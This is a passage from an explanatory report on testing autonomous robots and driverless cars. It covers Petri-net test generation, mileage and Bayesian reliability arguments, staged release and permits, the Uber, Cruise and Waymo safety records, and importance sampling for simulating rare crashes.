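3. **Abstract tests.** Software finds paths through each actor's model that satisfy a coverage criterion, such as including every permitted change of state. It then combines the paths of actors that interact.
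4. **Test data.** The tester divides each input, such as an obstacle's speed, into blocks of values that should have similar effects, and picks values from the blocks. This turns an abstract test into one that a simulator or test rig can run.

The number of tests depends heavily on the criterion for combining paths. The light has two paths, the passenger car five and the emergency vehicle six, which makes 60 combinations. The states in each combination can also occur in many orders. For paths with three, two and three states, there are 8!/(3! × 2! × 3!) = 560 orders. Andrews and colleagues put the total for the whole ramp at 241,920 tests. Their formula gives 82,556 for the paths they list, which is still far too many to be practical.

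They therefore prefer a weaker criterion called rendezvous coverage, which needs 350 tests. For the light and the two vehicles, the count is (2 + 1)(5 + 1)(6 + 1) − 1 = 125, because each actor follows one of its paths or none, and the case where no actor does anything is excluded.

Much of the reduction in tests comes from ignoring order. The pedestrian and the van have one path each, so the same formula gives (1 + 1)(1 + 1) − 1 = 3 tests: the pedestrian alone, the van alone, and both together. These three include only one of tests A, B and C, which use the same two paths and differ only in order.

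### The search-and-rescue example

The Petri-net version appears in Andrews, Abdelgawad and Gario (2016), *World Model for Testing Urban Search and Rescue (USAR) Robots*. The paper models a mock collapsed building with simulated victims, a standard test arena developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The model has six types of actor: survivors, non-survivors, parts of the building, rubble, debris and hazards. Each has a net with two or three states, and 12 paths describe how the actors affect one another.

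One of these paths runs from a part of the building to a hazard to a survivor, for example from a loose wall to a gas explosion to a trapped person. It gives 11 rendezvous paths. The test data have six inputs, with 7, 11, 4, 5, 4 and 3 possible values. Covering every combination takes 18,480 sets of data, but using each value at least once takes only 11, because no input has more than 11 values.

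| Choice of data | Tests for this path | Tests for all 12 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of values | 203,280 | 58,841,115 |
| Each value at least once | 121 | 1,878 |

Andrews and colleagues treat the larger totals as an upper bound and recommend the smaller ones, which leave most combinations untested. The type of structure and its condition alone form 77 pairs, such as unsafe stairs or a loose wall, and 11 sets of data can include at most 11 of these pairs.

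Andrews and colleagues also used a program called PIPE to find every reachable marking. For the six nets, it found 216 markings connected by 1,161 arcs. Multiplying the numbers of states in the nets (3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3) also gives 216, so every combination is reachable and the analysis ruled none out. With 12 nets, there were 13,824 markings and 161,280 arcs, too many to display usefully. They planned to switch to a toolbox that can handle about 10 trillion states, which is enough for 27 independent actors with three states each, but not 28.

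Some of the states would be difficult to stage. A survivor moves from "unrealized" to "realized" to "reported", but these states seem to describe what a rescuer has noticed more than what the survivor is doing. In a real run, those steps would depend partly on the robot's own perception. The study did not run its tests on a robot, so it provides no evidence about how many faults the tests would find.

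### Coloured nets and the cost of coverage

*Testing the Cooperation of Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Lill and Saglietti, 2014) uses Petri nets to model the robots themselves. Its example is a group of autonomous forklifts in a narrow warehouse lane, where two that meet head-on have to swap positions. The Petri nets are coloured, which means each token carries data, such as which forklift it represents, so the same diagram can describe any number of forklifts.

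The Petri net allows several levels of coverage. Testers can require the tests to cover every transition, which is a general action such as driving forward, or every event, which is that action with particular data, such as forklift 1 driving from segment 2 to segment 3. They can also require every state of the whole net, or every pair of successive states.

Higher coverage usually takes more tests, so Lill and Saglietti used a genetic algorithm to balance the two. It starts with random sets of tests and gives each set a score,

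w₁ × (share of the model covered) + w₂ × (how small the set is),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. It keeps the best sets, exchanges tests between others, and adds or removes tests at random. A second version, called Pareto optimisation, needs no weights. It keeps a range of sets for which no alternative is better in both coverage and size. These are the average numbers of tests needed for 100% coverage with three forklifts on five segments:

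| What the tests cover | Number in the model | Random generation | Weighted score | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Events | 72 | 25.2 | 24.2 | 17.7 |
| States | 261 | 106.2 | 76.9 | 63.2 |
| Pairs of states | 470 | 177.3 | 138.9 | 143.5 |

One or two tests usually cover every transition, whereas covering every pair of states takes about 140 tests even after optimisation. A report of "100% coverage" could refer to either kind of coverage. The Pareto version also shows testers how many tests they would save by accepting slightly lower coverage.

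Lill and Saglietti acknowledge that their criteria ignore how often events occur and how serious they are, so the tests can find faults but cannot measure risk or reliability. They recommend separate tests that reflect real use. Saglietti and Meitner's *Model-driven Structural and Statistical Testing of Robot Cooperation and Reconfiguration* (2016) added statistical testing to coloured-net models to quantify reliability, using autonomous trolleys as the example.

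### Adding probabilities

Four of the six possible orders for the pedestrian and the van include M5, in which the pedestrian is crossing while the van pulls out. If testers ran each order once, two-thirds of their tests would include this situation, but it would not necessarily occur on two-thirds of real approaches.

A stochastic Petri net gives each transition a rate and makes its waiting time random. When several transitions are enabled, the probability that a particular one fires first is its rate divided by the sum of their rates. Suppose that, on average, the pedestrian waits 10 seconds before stepping off and takes 10 seconds to cross, while the van waits 90 seconds before pulling out and takes 10 seconds to leave. The pedestrian moves first with probability 0.9, and the van then pulls out during the crossing with probability 0.1. The van moves first with probability 0.1, and the pedestrian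 then steps off before it has gone with probability 0.5. The probability of reaching M5 is therefore

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14.

If the van waits 190 seconds on average, the probability falls to about 0.07. The calculation is easy, but someone has to measure the rates first. Andrews and colleagues mention probabilistic analysis as an option but do not use it. Fixed rates also can't describe a pedestrian who watches the approaching car to decide when to step off the kerb, because the car's behaviour then changes the probabilities.

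Scenario languages attach probabilities more directly. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses Scenic, a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes. A program for heavy traffic might specify how the gaps between cars vary and choose any three-lane road in a city with equal probability. Some methods reviewed in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) take such distributions from recorded driving, so testers can estimate how often a scenario would occur.

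*A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (2022) describes simulated vehicles that respond to their surroundings. They reproduced all 18 of a US safety agency's pre-crash scenarios between vehicles, except for one variant, while an existing method could express only four effectively. When the researchers tested a real automated driving system against these vehicles, they found collisions that the existing method could not have expressed.

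### Deciding whether the response was right

None of these models supplies a test oracle. Test C specifies when the pedestrian and the van move, but not whether the car should stop, slow down or steer around them. A rule against collisions is not enough, since a car that never moves would usually pass.

This problem affected the most extensive trial of the method. *Model-based Testing of a Real-time Adaptive Motion Planning System* (Abdelgawad, 2017) and *Robust and Reliable Real-time Adaptive Motion Planning* (McLeod, 2019) applied the state-machine version to software that steers a robot among moving obstacles. The planner keeps a set of possible trajectories and switches between them as the obstacles move.

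McLeod's obstacles start at rest, move and stop again. Each obstacle after the first can start moving at the same time as the one before it, while that one is moving, or after it has stopped. Three obstacles therefore have 3 × 3 = 9 possible orders. McLeod ran each order 100 times in simulation, with positions and speeds drawn at random from the input blocks. The robot had 20 seconds to cross an area two metres square.

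The robot reached its goal in about half of the 900 tests. In 7% it stopped and stayed stuck. One cause was a fault in which a communication delay sometimes made the robot stop so close to an obstacle that the planner judged every way out unsafe. Another was that an obstacle had stopped beside the goal, and waiting may then have been the right response. The 7% figure does not separate these two causes. McLeod adds that the simulated obstacles were harsher than most people, who would usually slow down or move out of the way.

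When McLeod let the obstacles change speed once, there were 16 orders and 1,600 tests, and the robot got stuck in about 12% of the tests. These percentages don't measure how often the robot would fail in real use, because the model treats every transition as equally likely, as McLeod acknowledges. The trial shows that the method can reveal faults, but it doesn't show how much the systematic ordering helped, because there was no comparison with 900 purely random tests.

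In *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2026) generate the oracle along with the test. They consider it impractical to build a single model of everything a group of robots might do, and point out that robots can join or leave during a mission. Engineers instead write short scenarios that include rules for acceptable behaviour, written in a logic for describing sequences of events. A tool turns the rules into a program that checks each step as it happens. It can also choose the next step during the test, which helps when nobody can predict how the robots will respond.

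In one demonstration, three simulated rovers had to collect three items while avoiding forbidden zones. The testers froze one rover's satellite navigation position. The rover drove into a forbidden zone and was lost, and the command centre gave its task to another rover. The test passed because the requirement was to recover every item and keep at least two rovers. Even the lost rover's own checks for collecting an item and returning passed. The written rules did not cover whether a rover should notice that its reported position has stopped changing while it is driving.

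Peleska and colleagues object that Petri nets lack a simple, expressive notation and that generating tests from them often takes significant resources. They also know of no comprehensive study comparing scenario-based testing with testing from a single large model, so the choice still depends largely on argument.

### Learned components and recent work

None of these studies used Petri nets to test a learned component. McLeod's tests gave the planner the obstacles' positions directly, so they did not involve camera images or learned perception. *Model-Based Policy Synthesis and Test-Case Generation for Autonomous Systems* (Gu and Enoiu, 2023) comes closer, but it uses timed games instead of Petri nets. In its framework, the policy that chooses a vehicle's actions can be a neural network, and an automatic check of a model guarantees that the policy completes the mission. The generated tests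 examine the controller that follows the planned path, not the network. Their oracle is clear, because a test fails if the vehicle strays too far from the path and does not return in time.

The method's last step, picking one value from each block, would be harder to justify for learned perception, because it assumes that the system treats the other values in the block in much the same way. That is reasonable for a hand-written rule that compares a speed with a threshold, but much less so for an image classifier like the one that labelled a school bus an ostrich. A Petri net also controls what the actors do and when, but not how they look to a camera, so testers would have to add lighting, clothing and weather as inputs, then produce realistic images of every combination they chose. Scenic is closer to meeting this need, since developers can already use it to generate extra training data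 for rare situations, such as a broken-down car blocking the road.

Robotics and software testing remain so separate that *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of how roboticists test software, sets out to introduce each field to the other. Software testers still use Petri nets for ordinary programs. *From Resource Flow to Executable Tests* (2026) uses them to plan tests for programs that do several things at once, and uses a language model to write the test code. Some of its tests follow the net's rules until one event breaks them because a single condition is missing. In the example with the "road free" token, such a test would have the van pull out in front of the pedestrian, which is the test that the stricter net had removed.

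## Driverless cars: miles driven, repeated trials and staged release

McLeod's 900 simulated runs exposed faults in a robot's planner but could not measure how often it would fail in use. Testers can try to measure a driverless car's failure rate directly, either by driving the same short stretch many times or by sending a fleet into ordinary traffic and counting its crashes per mile.

### Three Teslas, ten runs each

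Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, used repeated trials. They picked three 2018 Model 3s at random from a car-sharing service in North Carolina, and the same person drove all three. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the cars were not driverless because the driver must be ready to take over. The car checks for this by sensing force on the steering wheel.

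In the highway test, each car drove a 5.2-mile stretch of interstate ten times at 70 miles per hour. The driver let go of the wheel until the car displayed an alert, moved the wheel slightly to clear it, and let go again. A cycle counted as a failure if the car stopped driving safely, for example by running onto the rumble strip. In a closed-track test, the cars approached a mock construction site at 25 miles per hour. A yellow line marked the shift into the next lane, and seven cones blocked the original lane.

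| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: successful cycles | 61 of 62 | 15 of 23 | 61 of 64 |
| Highway: unsafe failures | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Construction site: runs that avoided the cones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Construction site: runs with an alert to the driver | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Pooling the construction-site runs would give 20 successes in 30, a 67% success rate that matches none of the three cars, because two passed every run and Car 2 failed every run. A tester who had borrowed only one car would have had a two-in-three chance of getting one that always passed. With 95% confidence, ten passes in ten runs mean that car's failure probability is at most about 26%, but they provide no information about how another car would behave. The sample size for estimating how many Model 3s behave like Car 2 is three, and one bad car in three is compatible with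 anything from 1% to 91% of the fleet.

Individual cars also varied between runs. Cars 1 and 3 always avoided the cones but alerted the driver in only 13 of those 20 runs, although the layout and speed never changed.

Each car ran on the track on a different day, so the design cannot fully separate differences between cars from differences between days. For instance, the brightness of the sky varied with the angle of the sun. But Car 2 also did worst on the highway, on a different day, so the light is unlikely to explain both results. Bauchwitz and Cummings attribute much of the variation to the cars' computer vision and warn that over-the-air software updates may introduce hidden faults.

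The cars did best on what looked like the hardest test, a pair of extreme curves with no lane markings and a driver who ignored every alert, and worst at the apparently simple task of detecting that they were drifting out of their lane. Testers therefore can't assume that a car will pass an easier test because it passed a hard one. Bauchwitz and Cummings looked at four official and industry test programmes in the United States, Europe and South Korea, and none specified how to sample cars so that the results would hold for others of the same model.

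### How many miles would be enough

A few dozen runs can expose a gross fault, but fatal crashes are much too rare for this approach. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. If every mile is an independent trial, the formula for clean trials gives

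n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

Estimating the death rate precisely takes much longer. For a count of x random events, the 95% interval extends about 1.96√x on either side. To know the rate to within 20%, testers need 1.96/√x = 0.2, which takes 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

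Small improvements are also expensive to demonstrate. Let H be the human death rate and λ the cars' true rate. For the difference to stand out from chance, the distance must be about

n = 1.645² λ / (H − λ)².

If the cars are 20% safer than people, this comes to 5 billion miles. A much safer car is easier to distinguish from human drivers because the gap H − λ is larger.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the public started using the cars. They also noted that the number of miles needed depends strongly on which outcome is counted. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash.

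### Letting common crashes stand in for deaths

Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, thought the practical way forward was to measure crashes rather than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a message to a system-safety mailing list, he argued that seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from becoming fatal, whoever or whatever is driving. A test that measured crashes would need about a million miles of driving, which 100 cars could cover in a year.

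The shortcut assumes that the proportion of crashes that kill someone is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. For human drivers there is about one death for every 174 reported crashes. Suppose a driverless car crashes half as often, but each crash is four times as likely to be fatal, perhaps because the car avoids minor bumps but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian while travelling at full speed. The car would seem safer if judged by crashes alone, even though it would kill people at twice the human rate.

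Analysts who count more common events also need to know what kind of events they are. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. If a log shows four errors in 50,000 decisions but doesn't record their type, they could be four needless stops or four missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad prove that an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Better records are hard to make because, once the monitor has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and an analyst has to reconstruct it with a model.

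### Credit for earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out anything engineers knew about a car before it went on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) allows for evidence from design, simulation and separate safety monitors. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible death rate and revises those probabilities as the miles accumulate.

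Nobody can justify a probability for every possible fatality rate, and when there are no deaths in the data, the answer depends heavily on the probabilities the assessor made up. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor. Of all the sets of probabilities that fit this belief, it uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

In their main example, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal of ε = 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, which is 100 times better than human drivers. The least favourable case puts all the remaining probability just above the human rate H, where an unacceptable car is hardest to detect. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as people is

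C = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Hn)].

Setting C to 0.95 and solving for the distance gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (H − ε).

| Confidence in the goal before road testing (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance, while a sceptic needs considerably more. In the last row, someone who is already 95% sure needs no road test at all. These reductions are only as sound as the evidence behind θ, and it is a bold claim that a car is 90% likely to be 100 times safer than people. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on run-time assurance, in which simple monitors without learned components can bring the car to a safe stop.

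Under this method, a single death greatly increases the mileage needed to support a safety claim. To claim a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the 90%-confident assessor needs about 190 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion if one person does. The least favourable reading of a single death is that the car probably doesn't meet the goal, because a car that did might be so safe that a death was almost impossible. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message from 2025, one of the method's developers stresses that strong claims remain hard to prove and says that companies still make them on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

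### When the software or the city changes

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that drove them. Under that rule, a company that updates its cars' software every few weeks has to restart its count with each update, so it never accumulates many miles toward a claim.

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to carry over part of the evidence from an old version of a car to a new one. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the assessor who began with 90% confidence. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further testing. If φ is 99%, it needs another 19 million miles, and if φ is 80%, another 170 million. The same arithmetic applies when an unchanged car moves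 to a new city.

The 170 million miles look odd because the original car, starting from zero, needed only 69 million. The figure is higher because the assessor had direct evidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. If the engineers can also justify the original 90% confidence for the new version, they can assess it afresh and need fewer miles.

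### Permits and stages

No company can drive these distances before release, so companies open their services to the public gradually. In the summer of 2026, Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, was running several stages at once. Its new Hyundai cars had a specialist behind the wheel. In San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, it was about to remove the specialist and carry only its own employees. In Dallas and Houston, it had been serving people from a waiting list since February, and it opened the service to everyone in August. It would not carry passengers on Dallas freeways until it had tested there without a driver.

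California has a permit for each stage:

| Stage | Permit |
|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Testing permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | DMV driverless testing permit |
| Use by the public | DMV deployment permit |
| Carrying passengers free of charge | Pilot permit from the Public Utilities Commission |
| Charging fares | Deployment permit from the Public Utilities Commission |

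The DMV's approval covers a stated operating domain, so a company that wants to enter a new area has to apply again. Arizona has no comparable series of permits. The federal government does not approve driverless cars before they go into service either, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate them afterwards and force a recall.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives staged release a mathematical basis. It uses safe operation on a small scale to justify the next, larger scale, and sets the size of each step to keep the risk acceptable. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a car will practically never kill anyone, but has no idea how dangerous it is if that belief is wrong. Before the car has driven, the chance of a death could be as high as 10%. After some distance without a death,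 the chance of one over the same distance again is at most 2.6%, however dangerous the car might be. Over the next tenth of that distance, it is at most 0.4%. These limits are low because a very dangerous car would probably have killed someone already, and a slightly dangerous one is unlikely to do so soon.

Philip Koopman objects on the blog Safe Autonomy (2022) that this kind of reasoning exposes other road users to undue risk, both at first release and whenever a company phases in an update. Koopman would build up confidence in the argument for the car's safety instead of in its mileage. The example supports part of the objection, since its first miles depend entirely on the developer's 90%, and if that figure is unfounded, people in the street could be hurt before anyone finds out. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop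 and colleagues still regard the practice as inevitable, because any safety claim made before release has a real chance of being wrong.

### Tempe and San Francisco

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 happened during what is supposed to be the safest stage of testing, with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 360 feet away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and had ample room to stop.

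The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept switching. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and predicted her path afresh, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber had built in a pause to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

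This car would have passed a test that scored only detection. The fault was in how the internal world model linked one moment to the next, and testers could have found it by staging a slow crossing with a bicycle and reading the predicted paths. Nobody had tested the safety driver, who was there as a safeguard, in the same way as the software, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was in control.

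Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, passed the last stage of California's permit process in August 2023, when the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her and stopped. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

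Pulling out of traffic is usually right after a crash, but it was wrong here because the car's model of its surroundings no longer included the person underneath it. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, but this situation was too rare for those miles to have tested the response. The fault would barely show up in crash counts either, because an injury crash counts once whether or not the car makes the injuries worse.

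Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. Its first accounts to officials had left out the dragging. Staged release depends on regulators learning promptly about failures at the current stage, and in this case they relied on Cruise, which had the most to lose, to report them. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.

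### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same places:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
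|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated with the standard method for random counts, on the assumption that the human benchmark is exact. Given these intervals, chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, and the main question is whether the benchmark is fair.

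To build its human benchmark, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two cars. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the crash rate would make a driverless fleet look much worse than it is. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely by location. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

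Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers, whereas driverless-car companies must report even minor contacts to NHTSA. Waymo corrects the injury benchmark by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That correction is uncertain and may differ from city to city. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, but the reduction is still about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably biases those comparisons against its own cars.

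Insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, also support this. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re used them to examine 25 million of Waymo's miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. Waymo took part in that study, and its staff also wrote the main peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). However, outsiders can check the crash counts because the company publishes them with the matching federal report numbers.

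Waymo's improvement over the human benchmark varies by crash type. It had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. These front-to-rear collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studies this change in the mix across all US companies that report driverless crashes. Comparing proportions requires no mileage data, which avoids one source of error, but it cannot show whether crashes have become rarer. A changed mix also means that common crashes may be an unreliable proxy for deaths. Waymo's reduction in injuries overall, for example, would have understated its reduction in serious injuries, which was larger.

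### Where the record applies

The comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas with little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The system being tested also includes people, because a car in an unusual situation can request information from remote staff. The miles driven are enough to show that, under these conditions, Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes, and far fewer serious ones, than average human drivers on the same kinds of street. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

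It is still unclear how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers, and the company says it has driven too few miles to judge. Its total is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies to a car that doesn't change and has no deaths. At the national rate they used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo has had three crashes in the "serious injury or death" category, and anywhere from none to all three could have been fatal.

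The figures for a single city can be even weaker. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that human drivers in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance Waymo had covered there by its previous update, and that Waymo had none. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing no serious crashes over that distance.

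Waymo also pools data from all its software releases. By mid-2026 its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 17 million a month. Human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes, three or four serious crashes and 0.2 deaths over a month's mileage. A month is therefore long enough to notice if a new release has lost most of its advantage in injury crashes, but much too short to learn anything about deaths. The reduction in airbag crashes has barely changed over many updates, which is some indirect reassurance. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 airbag crashes against 78 expected in Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of 2024, a reduction of 83%. The figure for all five cities, after many more updates and several times the distance, is 82%.

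Some faults never appear in a crash rate. In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The Austin school district reported about 20 similar violations that school year, several of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. No child was hurt, so the violations do not raise the injury count. School buses are an ordinary part of the operating domain, yet the fault remained after more than 100 million miles of driving there. Earlier Waymo recalls followed collisions with a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains.

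The failed update also matters when deciding how far to trust a new version. An assessor who was 99% confident that the first fix had made the cars safe around school buses would have been wrong, and only further driving on real streets revealed that the fix had failed.

### From taxis to weapons

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects weapons that use AI to have the same kinds of trouble as driverless cars: perceiving things that are not there, handling uncertainty badly, planning poorly, and carrying hidden faults that emerge only in use. Cummings argues that relying on simulation alone to test weapons could be catastrophic, because real roads were needed to uncover such faults in cars, and recommends physical test ranges and standard evaluation methods developed through international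 collaboration. Cummings does not recommend banning AI in weapons, since the same technology has so many civilian uses, but considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons.

Understanding AI's article presents the opposite view, that the important fact about these cars is that they crash much less often than people do. On this view, a list of strange failures is no evidence of poor safety unless someone also counts the failures of the human drivers these cars replace. Uber's software and Waymo's had very different records, so a fault in one company's cars is weak evidence about the technology in general.

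Both readings fit the record. The school-bus violations support Cummings on hidden faults and on the need for testing in real surroundings. Waymo's injury figures show that a system can have such faults and still be much safer than the average driver in a defined operating domain. A similar result would be hard to obtain for a weapon. Waymo's result required hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary use, a benchmark built from police records of human driving, and streets full of people who were mostly trying to avoid a collision. Armed forces have no comparable figures for how many targets soldiers misidentify per engagement.

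## Simulated traffic that makes rare crashes frequent

Most developers have logged far fewer miles than Waymo's 271 million. Simulated miles are cheap and hurt nobody, but if the simulated traffic is realistic, crashes are as rare as on real roads, and the computer spends nearly all its time on trips where nothing happens. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan skipped most of those trips. They trained the simulated drivers around a car to drive dangerously at well-chosen moments, then corrected the crash count for how unlikely that behavior is. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

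### Why plain simulation is slow

In plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, testers run n independent trips through ordinary traffic and divide the number of crashes by n. If the true crash probability is p, the relative standard error, which is the typical error as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) when p is small.

Since np is the expected number of crashes, the precision depends on how many crashes the testers see rather than how many trips they run. An error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, which takes 100 million trips if the car crashes on one trip in a million. An error of 1% requires 10 billion trips, the figure that *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives for an event of the same probability.

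### Giving each crash a weight

Importance sampling makes crashes common and then discounts them. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular trip x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. Each crash gets the weight W(x) = P(x)/q(x), and the estimated crash probability is

(1/n) Σ W(x), summed over the trips that end in a crash.

Suppose a car crashes only if another driver cuts in close ahead and then brakes hard. In ordinary traffic, each of these happens on one trip in 1,000, independently, so the crash probability is one in a million. The tester raises both probabilities to one in ten. The car now crashes on one trip in 100, and every crash has the weight (0.001/0.1) × (0.001/0.1) = 0.0001. In 10,000 trips there are about 100 crashes, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million. The error is still about 10% because there are still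 about 100 crashes, but the tester has run 10,000 trips instead of 100 million.

Importance sampling can turn results from deliberately hard tests into a rate for ordinary roads, which Foretellix's author had no way to do. It corrects for each trip separately, but the tester must know how likely every trip was in the first place. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied the method to a single manoeuvre, in which a slower vehicle moves into the automated car's lane.

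### How bad weights hide crashes

Equal weights are the ideal case. Suppose the same car also crashes on one further trip in a million because an oncoming driver drifts across the centre line, so the true crash probability is two in a million. The tester did not think of drifting, so left its probability unchanged. Out of 100 test campaigns of 10,000 trips each, about 99 will contain no drifting crash. Their estimates will be close to one in a million, half the true value, with an apparent error of only 10%. In the remaining campaign, a drifting crash occurs with a weight of about 1.2 instead of 0.0001, and the estimate jumps to about 60 times the true value. The estimate is statistically unbiased because its average over all the campaigns is correct. But a tester runs only one campaign, which will probably underestimate the crash probability by about half while appearing reliable.

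Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that this can happen without any warning in the results. In their example, the system fails at either end of a bell curve, but the tester samples around only one end. If failures occur above 4 and below −3 on a standard bell curve, and the samples are centred on 4, the estimate settles at about 32 in a million, while the true figure is about 1,380.

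One remedy is to train a classifier to draw a boundary around every failure, and probably some safe cases too, so that any error overestimates the probability of failure. This is guaranteed only if every case more extreme than a known failure is also a failure. That assumption is reasonable for braking distances, but a learned component might detect a car that cuts in very close and miss one that leaves more room.

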